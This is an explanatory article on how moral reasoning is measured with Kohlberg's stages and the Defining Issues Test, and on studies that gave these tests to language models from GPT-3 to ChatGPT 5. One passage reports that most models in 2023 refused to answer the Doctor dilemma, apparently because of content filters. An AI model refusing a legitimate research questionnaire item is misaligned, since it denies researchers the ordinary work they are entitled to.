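# Measuring the level of moral reasoning in language models, and how it changes with context

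## How psychologists measure the level of a person's moral reasoning

Moral reasoning is how people work out what is right in a particular situation and justify their answer to others. Developmental psychologists study how it changes with age and education. A young child and a law student may both think that stealing is wrong, but they usually give different reasons. From the late 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that people move through a sequence of such reasons as they mature. He and his successors devised tests to place a person in that sequence. Since 2023, researchers have also given these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the results with scores from schoolchildren, students and other adults.

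Psychologists in this tradition score a person's reasons for a moral verdict and give the verdict itself little or no weight.

### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A local druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges more than Heinz can raise and won't lower the price because he wants to profit from his discovery. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Interviewers asked people whether he should have done that. According to BMCC's *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Development* (2021), a college teaching text, Kohlberg took little interest in whether they said yes or no. His interviewers then asked why, whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he was violating the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him.

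Kohlberg identified six stages of moral reasoning in the answers and grouped them into three levels. The table gives one reason of each kind, all supporting the same verdict that Heinz should steal the drug.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A reason for Heinz to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | It avoids punishment | God would punish him for letting his wife die |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | It serves one's own needs, or trades one favour for another | He needs her, and she would do the same for him |
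| Conventional | 3 | It wins approval and keeps relationships good | That is what good husbands do |
| Conventional | 4 | It upholds the law and the social order | The law punishes people who fail to help someone in danger |
| Post-conventional | 5 | It respects rights and fair procedures, even against existing law | Laws can be unjust, and the whole situation counts |
| Post-conventional | 6 | It follows universal ethical principles | Life is more important than property |

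The reasons at Stages 3, 5 and 6 follow Baylor University's *Moral Development*, and the two about punishment follow a teaching page from McGill University. The McGill page also gives reasons against stealing. One child might say that Heinz has to let his wife die because otherwise he will go to prison. This child disagrees with the child who fears God's punishment, but both reason from punishment. An adult who says that Heinz must not steal because stealing is illegal is at Stage 4, as is the adult who says he should steal because the law requires people to help. Psychologists therefore cannot infer a person's stage from their verdict, or their verdict from their stage.

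Kohlberg meant the order of the stages to rank the quality of moral reasoning as well as describe how it develops. In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, he called for a notion of moral development with both a philosophical and a psychological justification. For the philosophical justification, he drew on John Rawls, who asked readers to imagine people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Kohlberg built this kind of impartiality into Stage 6. Critics in moral philosophy later complained that he had tied a psychological scale to one philosopher's theory.

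He also made the strong claim that a stage is a "structured whole", a general way of thinking that organises someone's judgements on every subject. A person who reasons at Stage 4 about theft should also reason at Stage 4 about euthanasia and punishment. On this account, people move up one stage at a time, without skipping a stage or sliding back. Anne Colby and her colleagues published evidence for this progression in 1983, from a study that followed the same people over many years.

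James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, disagreed with Kohlberg. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) argued that people know several kinds of moral argument at once and use them in different proportions. The proportions depend partly on the kind of dilemma, how familiar it is, the ideology of the person's group and what other people are saying. On this view, moral development means using the higher stages more and the lower stages less. A few dilemmas are enough to find a person's stage if Kohlberg was right, but if Rest was right, a test samples the reasoning that its particular stories draw out, and researchers have to check whether other stories would draw out the same reasoning.

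### Three kinds of test

Kohlberg's method, the Moral Judgment Interview, requires people to produce their own reasons. An interviewer takes them through several dilemmas with follow-up questions, and trained raters then compare the transcript with a scoring manual. In the 1987 version of the scoring system, which Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life on, raters use four layers of classification to separate the content of an answer (such as law or affection) from its structure, the form of the justification. Since so much depends on the rater, the method needs evidence that raters agree. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, reports that Kohlberg had other judges score a sample of answers independently and found high agreement.

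But the interview is laborious, and few people in any country score as post-conventional. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, considered the second problem especially serious because Kohlberg had defined his whole sequence from the standpoint of Stages 5 and 6. They also noticed that interviewees tend to echo the theory their interviewer favours, since Kohlberg's participants talked like Rawls and those of his critic Carol Gilligan like feminists.

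In Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT) of 1974, people recognise reasons that the test supplies. After each dilemma they read 12 short considerations, written to represent different stages, and judge how important each would be in deciding the case. One item for the Heinz story is "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld"; another is about how natural it is for a loving husband to steal for his wife. The items are questions that contain only fragments of arguments, so none openly supports a verdict.

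Rest and his colleagues explained the fragments with the idea of a schema, a general knowledge structure in long-term memory that people build from experience and use to interpret new information. Each item states so little that readers have to fill in the rest of the argument. They see an item as important if it activates a schema they have developed and favour. If it activates none, it seems pointless or naive and they pass over it. Kohlberg was doubtful, and teased Rest's group that getting a developmental score from ticks on a form was like turning lead into gold.

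The German psychologist Georg Lind measured something different again: whether people hold arguments to the same standard when the arguments go against them. His Moral Judgment Test, which he later renamed the Moral Competence Test, contains two dilemmas. For each one the respondent gives an opinion and then rates six arguments in favour of the action and six against it, with one argument from every Kohlberg stage on each side. Ratings run from −4 to +4. The score, called C, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the stage of the arguments accounts for. Suppose someone gives +4 to every argument for their own side and −4 to every argument for the other. Stage then accounts for none of the variation, and C is 0. If the person instead rates each argument purely by its stage, whichever side it supports, C is 100. Someone may therefore admire Stage 6 arguments and still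 do badly, by admiring them only when they are convenient. (Lind's "competence" is this consistency. In work on language models the phrase "moral competence" usually has a wider sense, of giving appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter morally.)

### Scoring the Defining Issues Test

The DIT is the test that matters most for language models, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. For each dilemma:

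1. The respondent chooses a verdict: the character should act, should not act, or "can't decide".
2. The respondent rates each of the 12 items on a five-point scale, from no importance to great importance.
3. The respondent picks the four most important items and ranks them.
4. The scorer awards 4 points if the top-ranked item is post-conventional (Stage 5 or 6), 3 points if the second is, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth.

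The points, taken over all the dilemmas and expressed as a percentage, make up the P-score. The verdict plays no part in it.

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example for a single dilemma. A respondent ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 from first to fourth, and only items 12 and 3 are post-conventional. Item 12 earns 4 points for first place and item 3 earns 2 points for third. Four post-conventional items would earn 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points, so multiplying the respondent's total by 10 gives a percentage score of 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. If the same two items had been ranked third and fourth, the score would have been 10 × (2 + 1) = 30.

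A respondent who ranks items at random also earns points. If 3 of the 12 items are post-conventional, each of the four places has a 3 in 12 chance of holding one, and the expected score is 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 3/12 = 25. With 4 post-conventional items, it is 10 × 10 × 4/12, or 33.3. The Heinz, prisoner and newspaper dilemmas of the original test have 3 such items, and the other three dilemmas have 4. The highest possible score is 90 on a dilemma with 3 post-conventional items and 100 on a dilemma with 4, so the highest possible score on the full test is 95.

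Ranking the items at random gives an average P-score of about 29 over those six dilemmas. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports a mean of 28.7 among new college students and 23.0 among ninth graders, who are about 14 years old. The ninth graders scored below chance because they consistently preferred items from the lower stages. The new students scored near chance, presumably because they sincerely preferred a mix of higher- and lower-stage items. A P-score near 29 can therefore come from someone who thought about the items or from someone who ranked them without reading them.

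Rest's group built in several checks to tell the two apart. Some items are lofty, complicated nonsense, included to catch people who choose items for their style. In the 1999 revision, the scorer discards a form if its rankings give these items more than 10 points in total, using the same 4-3-2-1 weights. A second check compares the two tasks, since the item someone ranks first should not have a lower rating than the items ranked below it. The scorer also rejects forms that have too many gaps or give nearly every item the same rating.

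How strictly to exclude people is a matter of judgement. The older rules excluded 46 of the 200 people in the 1999 sample, and the newer rules only 8. The older rules excluded the youngest people at the highest rate, removing 58% of the ninth graders.

The P-score uses only part of the data. Rest and his colleagues eventually replaced Kohlberg's stages with three schemas and gave each its own score:

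- *Personal interest* combines Stages 2 and 3. It covers what the people in the story stand to gain or lose, including their affections.
- *Maintaining norms* corresponds to Stage 4. It covers law, duty, role and established practice.
- *Post-conventional* corresponds to Stages 5 and 6. It covers ideals that a community can share and that anyone may examine and criticise.

The grouping differs from Kohlberg's levels because it puts Stage 3, which he called conventional, with Stage 2. It omits Stage 1 because the test requires the reading ability of a 12-year-old. A person can also use more than one schema. When Rest and colleagues divided respondents from a pool of more than 40,000 completed tests into six types, based on which schema they preferred and how strongly, even the types with the strongest preference made some use of all three.

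A newer index, N2, also uses the ratings and the lower-stage items. The idea came from a dental school course, after which students ranked post-conventional items higher and rejected simplistic ones more firmly. Lind had pointed to the same widening gap between the two groups of items in the 1970s. To compute N2, the scorer subtracts the person's average rating of Stage 2 and 3 items from their average rating of Stage 5 and 6 items, then divides by the standard deviation of their ratings of all these items. The scorer multiplies the result by three, adds it to a figure almost identical to the P-score, and rescales the total so that N2 and P have the same mean and spread in a reference sample. Two people with the same P-score can therefore have different N2 scores if one of them also rates appeals to self-interest highly.

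Rest and colleagues tested the N2 index on 502 people who took an ethics course. N2 showed a clearer change in their scores from before the course to after it than P did, with a t statistic (the size of a change relative to its uncertainty) of 13.9 against 11.2. P is still easier for outsiders to report. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the manual it sells for the original test covers only the P-score, and its scoring service provides the other scores.

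The 1999 revision, DIT-2, uses N2 and the newer checks, and has five dilemmas instead of six. One is the Heinz dilemma with different details: a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. In the other four, a reporter has a damaging story about a political candidate, a school board chair must decide whether to hold a dangerous public meeting, a doctor considers giving a frail patient an overdose of painkiller, and students demonstrate against American foreign policy.

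### Evidence that the test works in people

A psychological test needs both reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which the test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers claim it measures. A child's shoe size, for example, can be measured reliably and increases with age, but it is not a valid measure of moral reasoning.

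The DIT is reasonably reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic with a maximum of 1, measures the extent to which people who score high on one part of a test also score high on the others. In the 1999 sample it was .76 for the P-score on the original test and .81 for N2 on DIT-2. When people take the test twice, their scores agree about as closely. The two versions, which tell different stories, correlated at .79 when Rest and colleagues applied the same index and checks to both. This is strong evidence that the score does not depend on the Heinz story in particular. All 11 stories together reached an alpha of .90, and the developers suspected that each shorter set covers somewhat different parts of morality.

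The case for validity rests on several kinds of evidence together. Education comes first, since anyone who claims to measure development has to show it. These are the averages from the 1999 sample, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Group | P-score, original DIT | N2, DIT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 23.0 (10.0) | 20.5 (9.7) |
| New college students | 28.7 (11.5) | 30.6 (14.4) |
| College seniors | 33.7 (14.1) | 40.4 (13.6) |
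| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 (13.1) | 53.3 (11.5) |

The averages rise steadily, but the groups overlap so much that one person's score is a poor guide to which group they belong to. The top group also came from only three fields, with 37 dentistry students, 13 seminarians and 3 doctoral students in moral philosophy. Larger datasets show the same general pattern, and education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores when samples range from junior high school to doctoral level. The more recent *Moral reasoning development norms for Defining Issue Test 2 (DIT2)* (2024) reports that scores generally rise with education, though not consistently.

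Comparisons between groups cannot show that individuals change, so Rest's group cited a dozen studies with 755 students in total, whose scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between their first and last years of college. In a review of more than 50 studies, courses built on discussing dilemmas raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. DIT scores also carry information beyond general intelligence and verbal ability, which suggests that the test measures more than reading ability.

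The link with behaviour is weaker. Of the 47 measures of helpful conduct or good professional decisions in one review, 32 had a statistically significant link with DIT scores. This count does not measure how strong the links are.

Statisticians have also tested whether the items fall into three groups. In *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2020) compared a model with only the three schemas to one that adds a general factor of moral judgement shared by all the items. Both models fitted their undergraduates' answers acceptably, but the one with the general factor fitted better, which gives some support to reporting a single overall score.

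### The main objections

Nicholas Emler and his colleagues argued in 1983 that the DIT measures political liberalism rather than moral maturity. Scores do correlate with political attitudes, typically at .40 to .65. Rest and colleagues replied by comparing the DIT's N2 score with answers to a questionnaire on civil liberties, which covers matters such as free speech, abortion and gay rights. The two still correlated at .51 after they controlled for political identity and religious fundamentalism, so the score measures more than political identity. But the questionnaire itself measures contested political opinions, and a conservative critic could fairly ask why holding particular ones should count as evidence of better reasoning.

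Religion raises a related difficulty, because Rest's definition excludes appeals to God's will that a person will not open to scrutiny. Winder (2009), in *Macromorality and Mormons*, found that religious orthodoxy influences DIT-2 scores, and suspected that the "maintaining norms" items do not measure what their name suggests.

Critics accuse Kohlberg's interview of cultural bias for a similar reason. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed the cross-cultural research that used the interview and found the lower stages almost everywhere, but post-conventional answers mainly in cities and hardly at all in village and tribal societies. People there may reason less abstractly about institutions, or scorers using the manual may fail to recognise principles that stress solidarity with the group over individual rights. Snarey thought the second explanation was part of the answer.

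Rest's group dropped Kohlberg's assumption that all cultures share one sequence and treated it as a question for research. They also broadened the definition of post-conventional thinking to cover most modern moral philosophers, including conservative and communitarian ones. Some evidence from outside the United States supports the order of the stages. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort typical statements by moral sophistication, and the students' order agreed with Kohlberg's. Both groups were students in European school systems, so the result may not extend to the villages Snarey discussed.

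Carol Gilligan objected in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had worked out his stages from interviews with boys and men. She argued that women more often reason from care and responsibility within relationships, and that the scale would place such reasoning at Stage 3. DIT scores do not show the disadvantage for women that this argument implies. Sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores, and in the 2024 norms women score higher than men on both the post-conventional index and N2 at every level of education.

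The deeper part of her complaint still applies, however. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* includes a concern for maintaining good relationships in the personal interest score, along with direct advantage to the actor. A man or woman who ranks loyalty to a friend first gets no credit for it.

Rest and colleagues accepted a limit of this kind. They thought Kohlberg's theory was useful mainly for macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers, rather than micromorality, which concerns courtesy, loyalty and care between people who know each other. The centre that now runs the DIT also offers Intermediate Concepts Measures, a family of tests that each cover the moral concepts of one profession or group.

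Jonathan Haidt raised a different objection in his 2001 article *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He argued that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition and then assemble reasons for it, as a lawyer does for a client. If so, a test that scores people's reasons measures how well they justify their verdicts rather than how they reach them. Rest's group had already accepted much of this two years earlier, when they denied that people have access to the processes behind their own moral judgements. They used this to argue for the DIT over Kohlberg's interview, because the interview depends on people explaining themselves, while the DIT lets unspoken preferences shape the ratings.

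That defence is limited, because after choosing a verdict, people may find a consideration important just as easily as they can invent one. The most relevant evidence is a measure of how well the items a person rates highly fit the verdict they choose. The fit is closer among people with one dominant schema, but this correlation cannot show whether the reasons or the verdict came first.

Recognising a good reason is easier than producing one, as Rest and his colleagues acknowledged. Most people could pick their telephone number of ten years ago from a list of five, but far fewer could recite it. Rest and his colleagues saw this as a strength of testing recognition. Small children speak grammatically without being able to state a rule of grammar, so an interview that asked them for the rules would underrate them. By the same argument, Kohlberg's interview underrates people who grasp post-conventional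 ideas but cannot put them into words, which would explain why it finds so few post-conventional reasoners.

A critic can use the same example to argue that the DIT gives credit for arguments its respondents could not construct or defend. The nonsense items guard against respondents who fall for grand but meaningless language, but not against those who have learned which meaningful considerations educated people treat as weighty. Scores on separate tests of how well people comprehend moral arguments correlate with DIT scores in the .60s. This is substantial, but a correlation of .6 means that measured comprehension accounts for only about 36% of the variation in DIT scores.

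## The view that stage tests give an informative score for language models

Early tests of ethics in language models mostly compared a model's verdicts with those of human annotators. Tanmay and colleagues objected that annotators bring the assumptions of their own countries and politics, and that a yes or no doesn't show what a model considered. They also doubted that any one set of values could suit every user, language and application, so they cared less about whether a model holds approved values than about how well it weighs conflicting ones. In 2023 they gave seven models the DIT because Rest had designed it to measure a similar ability in people.

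Other researchers have since done the same. They also think the score is informative, meaning that it reflects how a model handles moral problems and lets people compare models with each other and with human groups.

### The case for the DIT

A model can give an acceptable verdict but rank poor reasons for it highly, which a test that recorded only verdicts would miss. The original DIT includes the Webster dilemma, in which a shop manager considers hiring a member of a minority whom the customers dislike. All the models in the 2023 study agreed on what he should do, but they all scored badly because they ranked too few post-conventional considerations among the most important.

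Scoring the DIT leaves little room for judgement. Each item already has a stage, so two scorers with the same rankings will always calculate the same P-score. When models answer in their own words, a person or a model has to classify the answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses a model judge, a language model that assigns another model's answer to one of Kohlberg's stages. It therefore also had to check whether three such judges (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3) agreed with one another.

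Rest objected to interviews because people's explanations are a poor guide to how they reach a judgement. This objection applies at least as strongly to chatbots. When a user asks a chatbot to explain its answer, the explanation it generates may not describe the computation that produced the answer, and may just follow hints in the question. DIT items offer fewer hints because none of them openly supports a verdict.

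There is also a large record of how people score on these tests. By one estimate, about 400 studies used the DIT between 1974 and 1988. Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning development*, based their norms for the DIT-2 on 73,740 people aged 12 to 95 who took it between 2011 and 2020. A test written for language models starts with no such record. But a researcher who uses the human record to interpret a model's score has to assume that a high score means the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

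If the score is informative, it should also rank models consistently with what researchers know about them from other sources. The 2023 study is the main evidence that it does.

### Seven models in 2023

Tanmay and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of ChatGPT (December 2022 and July 2023), along with Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's Llama2-Chat. These models are now old, and the results matter mainly as the starting point for later work.

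The researchers bought the original DIT from the University of Alabama and used five of its six dilemmas: Heinz, Newspaper, Student, Webster and Prisoner. They left out the Doctor dilemma, about a suffering patient and an overdose of painkiller, because most of the models would not answer it. They suspected content filters were responsible.

They also wrote four dilemmas of their own, partly to bring in other cultures and partly to have stories that no model could have seen in training:

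- Monica did most of the work on a scientific paper and considers giving first authorship to her friend Aisha.
- Timmy can go to his friend's wedding or fix an urgent bug that threatens his customers' privacy.
- Rajesh, a teacher in a small town in northern India, eats meat in a neighbourhood of strict vegetarians. A landlord will rent him a house if he does so only in secret.
- The country of Auroria can share its inventions with a poor neighbour or profit from its large investment in research.

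Each of the four researchers wrote one story with 12 items. All four then independently labelled every item with a Kohlberg stage, and they rewrote any item they could not agree on. Rest and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to write new dilemmas for the DIT-2 and encouraged others to try. But they also checked the new stories against the old ones by giving both to the same people, whereas Tanmay and colleagues report no human scores for their four stories.

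The prompt contained the story and the 12 items, followed by the test's usual three tasks. Language models often favour an option because of its position in a list. To reduce this effect, the researchers put the 12 items in eight different orders and the three possible verdicts in all six possible orders. This gave 8 × 6 = 48 versions of each dilemma, or 432 prompts for a model that answered all nine dilemmas. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of each word, to 0, so differences between the 48 answers should come almost entirely from the order of the options.

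A respondent who ranks items at random would average 30.56 over the nine dilemmas, and the highest possible average is 96.67. GPT-3 scored 29.84 and GPT-4 scored 55.68, with the other models in between. PaLM-2 gave no answer to the Prisoner dilemma, so the researchers also compared all seven models on the remaining eight:

| Model | Average P-score on eight dilemmas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.81 |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 56.44 |
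| Llama2-Chat | 52.85 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.24 |
| ChatGPT (July 2023) | 51.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.48 |
| GPT-3 | 31.20 |
| Random ranking | 31.25 |

This order is broadly what one would expect, with the oldest model at the bottom and GPT-4, the most capable at the time, at the top. But two results are surprising. The later version of ChatGPT scored lower than the earlier one, which the researchers connected with contested claims that ChatGPT was getting worse. Llama2-Chat also scored higher than GPT-3.5, a model more than twice its size. Someone who holds that the score is informative can welcome such exceptions, because researchers would learn nothing new from a score that only tracked a model's size or age.

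The largest gap, 18 points, is between GPT-3 and the other six models, which all fall within 10 points of each other. GPT-3 could not handle the full prompt, so Tanmay and colleagues gave it a shorter one that left out the ratings. Even then, it often ranked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, regardless of their content. They concluded that GPT-3 was incapable both of moral reasoning and of following complex instructions. But its failure to follow instructions is enough to explain its score, so the score is little evidence about its moral reasoning.

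If a person had filled in the form this way, Rest's group would have wanted to discard it. They tuned their checks on fake forms, filling in some from a table of random numbers and others so that the answers made the shape of a Christmas tree. Their main check compares rankings with ratings, so it cannot work on GPT-3's answers, which contain no ratings. The study therefore distinguishes well between a model that cannot do the task and models that can, but it is much weaker evidence for the order of the six that can.

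Scores also varied between dilemmas. Most models did well on the Timmy and Newspaper dilemmas, while all of them did poorly on Prisoner and Webster. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on the Newspaper dilemma but worse than most other models on Rajesh's. The previously published dilemmas and the new ones both include easy and hard cases, so prior publication alone does not explain the differences.

Tanmay and colleagues report that no model beat chance on two of the nine dilemmas, presumably Prisoner and Webster. Their averages suggest that GPT-4 did slightly better than chance on Prisoner. It averaged 55.68 across all nine dilemmas and 58.81 without Prisoner, which implies a Prisoner score of about 31 (9 × 55.68 − 8 × 58.81), compared with 25 for chance. Both 31 and 25 are far below GPT-4's average, so a user who knew only the average would expect it to do much better on this dilemma.

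### A shorter test with ChatGPT

Hyemin Han, an educational psychologist at the University of Alabama, ran a small trial in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (Han, 2023). He gave the free version of ChatGPT the behavioural DIT, a shorter form of the test. Psychologists had tried out this shorter form on 353 college students in *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*. It contains the Heinz, Newspaper and Prisoner dilemmas. After giving a verdict on each dilemma, the respondent answers eight questions. Each question offers three reasons, one from each of Rest's schemas, and the respondent picks the most important. The P-score is the percentage of post-conventional picks.

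ChatGPT picked the post-conventional reason 11 times out of 24, for a P-score of 45.83. Han compared this with the scores of 1,596 undergraduates, which had a median of 50.00 and a mean of 52.61. ChatGPT's score was at the 40th percentile. Han cautiously concluded that its moral reasoning might be comparable to undergraduates'.

ChatGPT was one post-conventional pick short of the students' median, which is the smallest possible shortfall. But a respondent who picks at random has a one in three chance of a post-conventional pick on each question and would make 11 or more about 14% of the time, so a single trial of this length cannot rule out that ChatGPT was guessing.

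ChatGPT's written reasons make it less likely that it was guessing. When Han asked it to explain its answers, it argued that Heinz should steal the drug because of the value of life and the duty to preserve it, and that the principal should not stop the student newspaper because of freedom of expression. But it said the neighbour should report the escaped prisoner, citing the law, accountability and the integrity of the justice system, which Rest's group would class under maintaining norms. Every model also had difficulty with the Prisoner dilemma in the study by Tanmay and colleagues, which used different items and a different format. This suggests that the weak result is not specific to one list of items, although both studies included versions of ChatGPT.

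Han then asked ChatGPT to read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, draw out its moral lessons and use them to reconsider the prisoner's case. This time ChatGPT said that the neighbour should not report him, citing reasons such as rehabilitation, benefit to the community and the balance between justice and mercy. Han took this as a sign that ChatGPT could learn from one moral text and apply the lesson elsewhere. But the change also makes it harder to assign ChatGPT a stage, because after a strong hint it moved within one conversation between kinds of reasoning that usually take people years to move between.

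### Chatbots from 2025

Jiayu Han and Chua (2026) report the most recent full results in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*. In the last week of August 2025, they gave the DIT-2 to Anthropic's Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. They used three prompts for each of the five stories and repeated the test ten times with each chatbot, which produced 600 responses. All four chatbots answered the story about the doctor and the painkiller, although most models had refused the original Doctor dilemma two years earlier.

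The table gives the averages over ten runs.

| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | Post-conventional (P) | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

The DIT-2 also sorts respondents into seven types by which schema they prefer and whether the preference is clear ("consolidated") or mixed ("transitional"). The test classified all four chatbots as consolidated post-conventional, the highest type, in every run.

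The three schema scores add up to exactly 100 for each chatbot. Unless the researchers rescaled them, the chatbots never ranked any of the test's lofty-sounding but meaningless items among their top four, which is a reason to take the scores seriously.

Han and Chua found no significant difference between Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 on the P-score or N2, and both scored significantly higher than the other two chatbots. They write that ChatGPT 5 scored higher on personal interest than the two versions of Claude, but in their tables it has the lowest personal interest score of the four chatbots.

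Newer versions did not always score higher. ChatGPT 5 scored 4.4 points higher than ChatGPT 4o on the P-score, but Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points lower than Claude 4. The P-scores of these two Claude versions varied by only one or two points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments to Claude 4.1's training may have constrained its reasoning, but they did not test this.

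Their ten runs also measure a narrower kind of variation than the 48 versions in the 2023 study. Every run used the same prompts, so the small differences between runs show only how much a chatbot's answers to identical text vary. They can't show whether Claude 4 would still beat Claude 4.1 if the items were in a different order.

Han and Chua go further than their evidence when they write that chatbots show developmental patterns parallel to those of people. They tested four finished products and no people. In one of their two comparisons between an older and a newer version, the newer version scored lower, a decline that Kohlberg's theory does not allow in a person.

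There appears to be no published DIT result for any model released in 2026.

### What "graduate-student level" means

The best-known claim from this research is that GPT-4 reasons about morality at the level of a graduate student. Tanmay and colleagues made this claim in 2023. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where one of them now works, repeated it in *Machines and morality* (2024), an article about the group's later study of the DIT in six languages.

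The claim depends on which figures for graduate students are used, because a P-score of 42 falls in the college range in one set and the graduate range in another. Citing the 1990 edition of the DIT manual, Tanmay and colleagues give P-scores of about 20 for junior high school pupils, 30 for senior high school pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, a 2025 preprint that tested seven chatbots on the DIT-2 and on a test for school leaders, gives 38.5 to 42.3 for people at graduate level.

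| Where the figure appears | Who the people are | P-score |
|---|---|---|
| Tanmay and colleagues, from the 1990 manual | Graduate students | 53–63 |
| Rest and colleagues' 1999 sample | Students of dentistry, divinity and moral philosophy | 53.9 |
| The 2025 preprint | "Graduate-level" participants | 38.5–42.3 |

The preprint's abstract cites no source for its range. The 2024 norms by Gungordu and colleagues are a plausible source because they cover the same version of the test and report scores by level of education, but this is unconfirmed.

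The gap has several possible causes. The higher figures come from people who took the original DIT in the twentieth century, and those people may have been an unusual selection of graduates. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports that professionals in political science and philosophy had the highest P-scores in the early research, so high that Rest used them to set the top of the scale. A norm that includes many such people will be higher than one that covers every kind of graduate programme. If the lower range does come from the recent database, it probably covers a much wider mix of students. Graduate students may also have changed, but we can't tell from these figures.

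How the models compare with people depends on which norm is used. If the graduate range is 53–63, GPT-4's score of 55.68 is typical of a graduate student, and the other six models fall below graduate level. If the range is 38.5–42.3, GPT-4 scores more than 13 points above the top of it, and on the eight dilemmas that all seven models answered, every model except GPT-3 also scores above the top. The preprint gives ChatGPT-4 a P-score of 44, which is above graduate level by the preprint's own norm but at college level by the norm that Tanmay and colleagues used.

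The four chatbots from 2025 have P-scores from 57.6 to 63.8, which puts them either level with graduate students or at least 15 points ahead of them.

The claim that only GPT-4 reached the graduate-student level depends on a single dilemma, even if one accepts the 53–63 range for that level. On the eight dilemmas other than Prisoner, the December 2022 version of ChatGPT also falls in the range, with a score of 56.44, and Llama2-Chat misses the range by 0.15 points.

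The human figures also come from a different set of dilemmas. People in the 1990 norms took the original DIT, which includes the Doctor dilemma that the models' scores leave out. Nearly half of the models' average comes from the four new dilemmas, and nobody knows whether a graduate student would score higher or lower on those than on the originals.

Hyemin Han's comparison is the soundest in this respect, because his students answered the same 24 questions as ChatGPT and he scored them in the same way. It also gave the least favorable result, with ChatGPT slightly below the median undergraduate, although he tested only one model once. A P-score means little without norms for the same test. The students averaged 52.61, which would be almost graduate level on the 1990 figures for the full DIT.

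Comparing models that took the same items in the same way is a safer use of the scores. For example, Han and Chua's data support the claim that ChatGPT 5 gave more weight to post-conventional items than ChatGPT 4o did, on the five stories tested and with the wording used. This is less striking than a comparison with graduate students, but it doesn't require human norms.

### What the researchers concede

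Tanmay and colleagues write that the known criticisms of the DIT are reason enough "not to take the numbers at their face value". They see the uneven results across dilemmas as a sign of gaps in the models' reasoning. They don't claim to know why GPT-4 scored so high, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. Either the training included many examples of post-conventional reasoning, or the ability may have emerged without them.

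One of them, Monojit Choudhury, warned in 2024 that models might be more logical than people in some sense but also "more biased to certain values", according to MBZUAI. He called this dangerous and would prefer models that can reason well from any set of values, so that users or developers can supply their own.

A P-score is a poor measure of reasoning ability. If a user asked a model to reason from respect for law and tradition, and it did so perfectly, it would rank the items about maintaining norms first and receive a low score. The DIT gives credit for preferring certain reasons, so treating the score as a measure of reasoning ability requires accepting Kohlberg's and Rest's claim that those reasons are better.

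Hyemin Han calls his evidence rudimentary and leaves open whether language models are moral agents. He is mainly interested in their practical use, for example as simulated participants in research on moral education. He also points out that moral reasoning does not by itself predict what people are motivated to do. Jiayu Han and Chua acknowledge that they tested only four chatbots, and only ten times each, but they do not list the use of a human test on chatbots as a limitation.

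## The view that high scores reflect learned moral language

A model could also get a high score because it has learned which moral language people admire. Developers first train a chatbot to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then train it further to give the kind of answer people want. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes another method, Constitutional AI, in which developers train the model to evaluate its own outputs against written principles. An answer that cites rights, dignity and the prevention of harm will probably do well under both methods.

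Stage tests give high scores to answers that appeal to rights and fair procedures (Stage 5) or universal principles (Stage 6). People usually develop this language over years of education and experience, so psychologists have some reason to treat it as a sign of how a person thinks. A model may have learned the language without the thinking that usually accompanies it in people.

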